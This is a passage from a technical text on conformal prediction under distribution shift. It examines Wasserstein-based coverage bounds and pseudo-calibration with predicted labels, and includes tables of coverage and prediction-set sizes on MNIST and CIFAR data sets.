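The ∞-Wasserstein distance is sensitive to a single outlier. The ordinary Wasserstein distance W instead measures the average distance within pairs, using the pairing that makes this average smallest. Xu, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Wasserstein-Regularized Conformal Prediction under General Distribution Shift*, use it for regression and show that

change in coverage ≤ √(2 · C · W),

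where W is the distance between the old and new score distributions and C again limits the density of the old scores.

The square root arises because a shift of a given size removes the most coverage by moving only the scores just below the threshold over it. If the scores have density C there, a share p of them lies within p/C of the threshold, at an average distance of p/(2C). Moving them all across means an average movement of p²/(2C) over the whole population. Setting this average equal to W gives p = √(2 · C · W).

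When only the inputs change, W is at most κ times the average movement of the inputs, where κ is the Lipschitz constant of the score. The table compares the two bounds for C = 2 and a distance of 0.02 (author's calculation).

| Lipschitz constant | Loss if no input moves more than 0.02 | Loss if inputs move 0.02 on average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 points | 28 points |
| 5 | 20 points | 63 points |
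| 12.5 | 50 points | 100 points |
| 25 | 100 points | 100 points |

To bring the average-distance bound down to 4 points at a constant of 1, the inputs could move by only 0.0004 on average.

Xu and colleagues also allow the relation between inputs and answers to change. They multiply the size of that change by a factor η, the largest ratio, over all pairs of inputs, of the difference in scores to the difference in true answers. This factor can easily be infinite, because two inputs with the same true answer have different scores if the model is right about one and wrong about the other. The combined bound is then vacuous for any value of κ.

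The method trains a network with a penalty on the Wasserstein distance between score distributions and gives more weight to calibration examples that resemble the new inputs. In practice, it does not depend on κ or η. On six data sets, including traffic speeds and the spread of epidemics, the average difference between actual and target coverage fell to 3.2%. The prediction sets were on average 37% smaller than those of a method that guards against the worst mixture of the training distributions. But the penalty does not guarantee coverage on any particular new distribution.

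To test the theory, they measured how well the Wasserstein distance between old and new scores predicted which shifts would change coverage most in each data set. The rank correlation, which is 1 for a perfect match, ranged from 0.57 to 0.90 and was higher than for total variation on five of the six data sets. A larger distance usually means a larger change in coverage. These results do not show how close the bound √(2 · C · W) comes to the observed change, because the rank correlation can be high even when the bound is far too large everywhere.

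### Calibrating on predicted labels

Sometimes the defender has new images but no labels for them. Pseudo-calibration uses the classifier's own predictions as if they were the true labels and computes the threshold from the resulting scores. Siahkali and colleagues use the highest other logit minus the label's own logit as the score, and prove that coverage on the new data is at least

1 − α − (ramp loss on the old data) − L · ρ̄.

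Here ρ̄ is the average distance between old and new images of the same class, when they are paired to minimize that average. The ramp loss is 1 for a wrong prediction, 0 for a correct prediction with a margin of at least 1, and between 0 and 1 for a correct prediction with a smaller margin.

This method is weak to begin with. The predicted label's score is at most zero, and every other label's score is at least zero. A finite threshold is therefore at most zero, and apart from ties each set is either empty or contains only the predicted label, so coverage cannot exceed the classifier's accuracy on the new images.

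The source-tuned version replaces the predicted label with a random one wherever the classifier's uncertainty exceeds a cut-off, which the defender chooses using labelled old data. Random labels usually have higher scores, so the threshold rises and the sets grow. Siahkali and colleagues prove that this never reduces coverage, but they don't prove that coverage reaches the target.

These methods were tested by changing the appearance of images and adding Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. The target coverage was 80%. Each table cell gives the observed coverage, followed by the average set size.

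| Data set and noise | Ordinary sets, calibrated on old data | Predicted labels | Source-tuned | True labels of new data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, σ = 0.7 | 72.1% (0.73) | 78.4% (0.80) | 90.1% (0.97) | 79.8% (0.81) |
| MNIST, σ = 2.0 | 23.9% (0.41) | 33.4% (0.80) | 52.5% (2.27) | 80.3% (5.52) |
| CIFAR-10, σ = 0.3 | 75.9% (0.91) | 70.0% (0.79) | 90.1% (1.46) | 80.2% (1.02) |
| CIFAR-10, σ = 1.5 | 30.0% (0.83) | 29.1% (0.79) | 78.4% (4.84) | 80.0% (5.06) |
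| CIFAR-100, σ = 0.3 | 75.4% (4.52) | 42.0% (0.80) | 93.1% (15.2) | 79.6% (5.76) |
| CIFAR-100, σ = 0.7 | 56.0% (5.01) | 26.4% (0.81) | 86.1% (24.6) | 79.7% (17.1) |

The ordinary sets lost about 4 points of coverage on CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.3 but 50 points at σ = 1.5. Predicted labels helped on MNIST, where the classifier is good, but made results much worse on CIFAR-100. Source tuning usually gave more than 80% coverage, often with sets much larger than necessary, but on MNIST at σ = 2.0 its coverage was well below that.

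Siahkali and colleagues compare predicted with observed coverage on MNIST and CIFAR-10. Their main predicted curves fall as the noise increases and stay below the observed coverage of the sets calibrated on predicted labels, as they should. However, these curves replace the last two terms of the bound with the ramp loss on the new images. Computing that loss requires true labels, so a user without them has to rely on L · ρ̄.

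That version of the bound is useful only for small shifts. Suppose the classifier correctly labels two images from different classes, a distance D apart, each with a margin of at least 1. The score of either label must change by at least 2 between the images, so L is at least 2/D. With an 80% target, the bound is positive only if ρ̄ is less than 0.4 · D, even when the ramp loss is zero. Normal noise with σ = 0.3 has a typical length of 16.6 on a CIFAR image. If ρ̄ is about that large and two such images are 15 apart, L · ρ̄ is at least 2.2, so the bound guarantees no coverage (author's calculation). The observed coverage at that noise level was 70.0%.

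The simpler bound C · L · ρ does not apply to this experiment, because normal noise can be arbitrarily long, so ρ is infinite. If the defender cut the noise off at its typical length of 16.6, the bound would be below 10 points only if C · L were less than 0.006. The observed loss of coverage was about 4 points.
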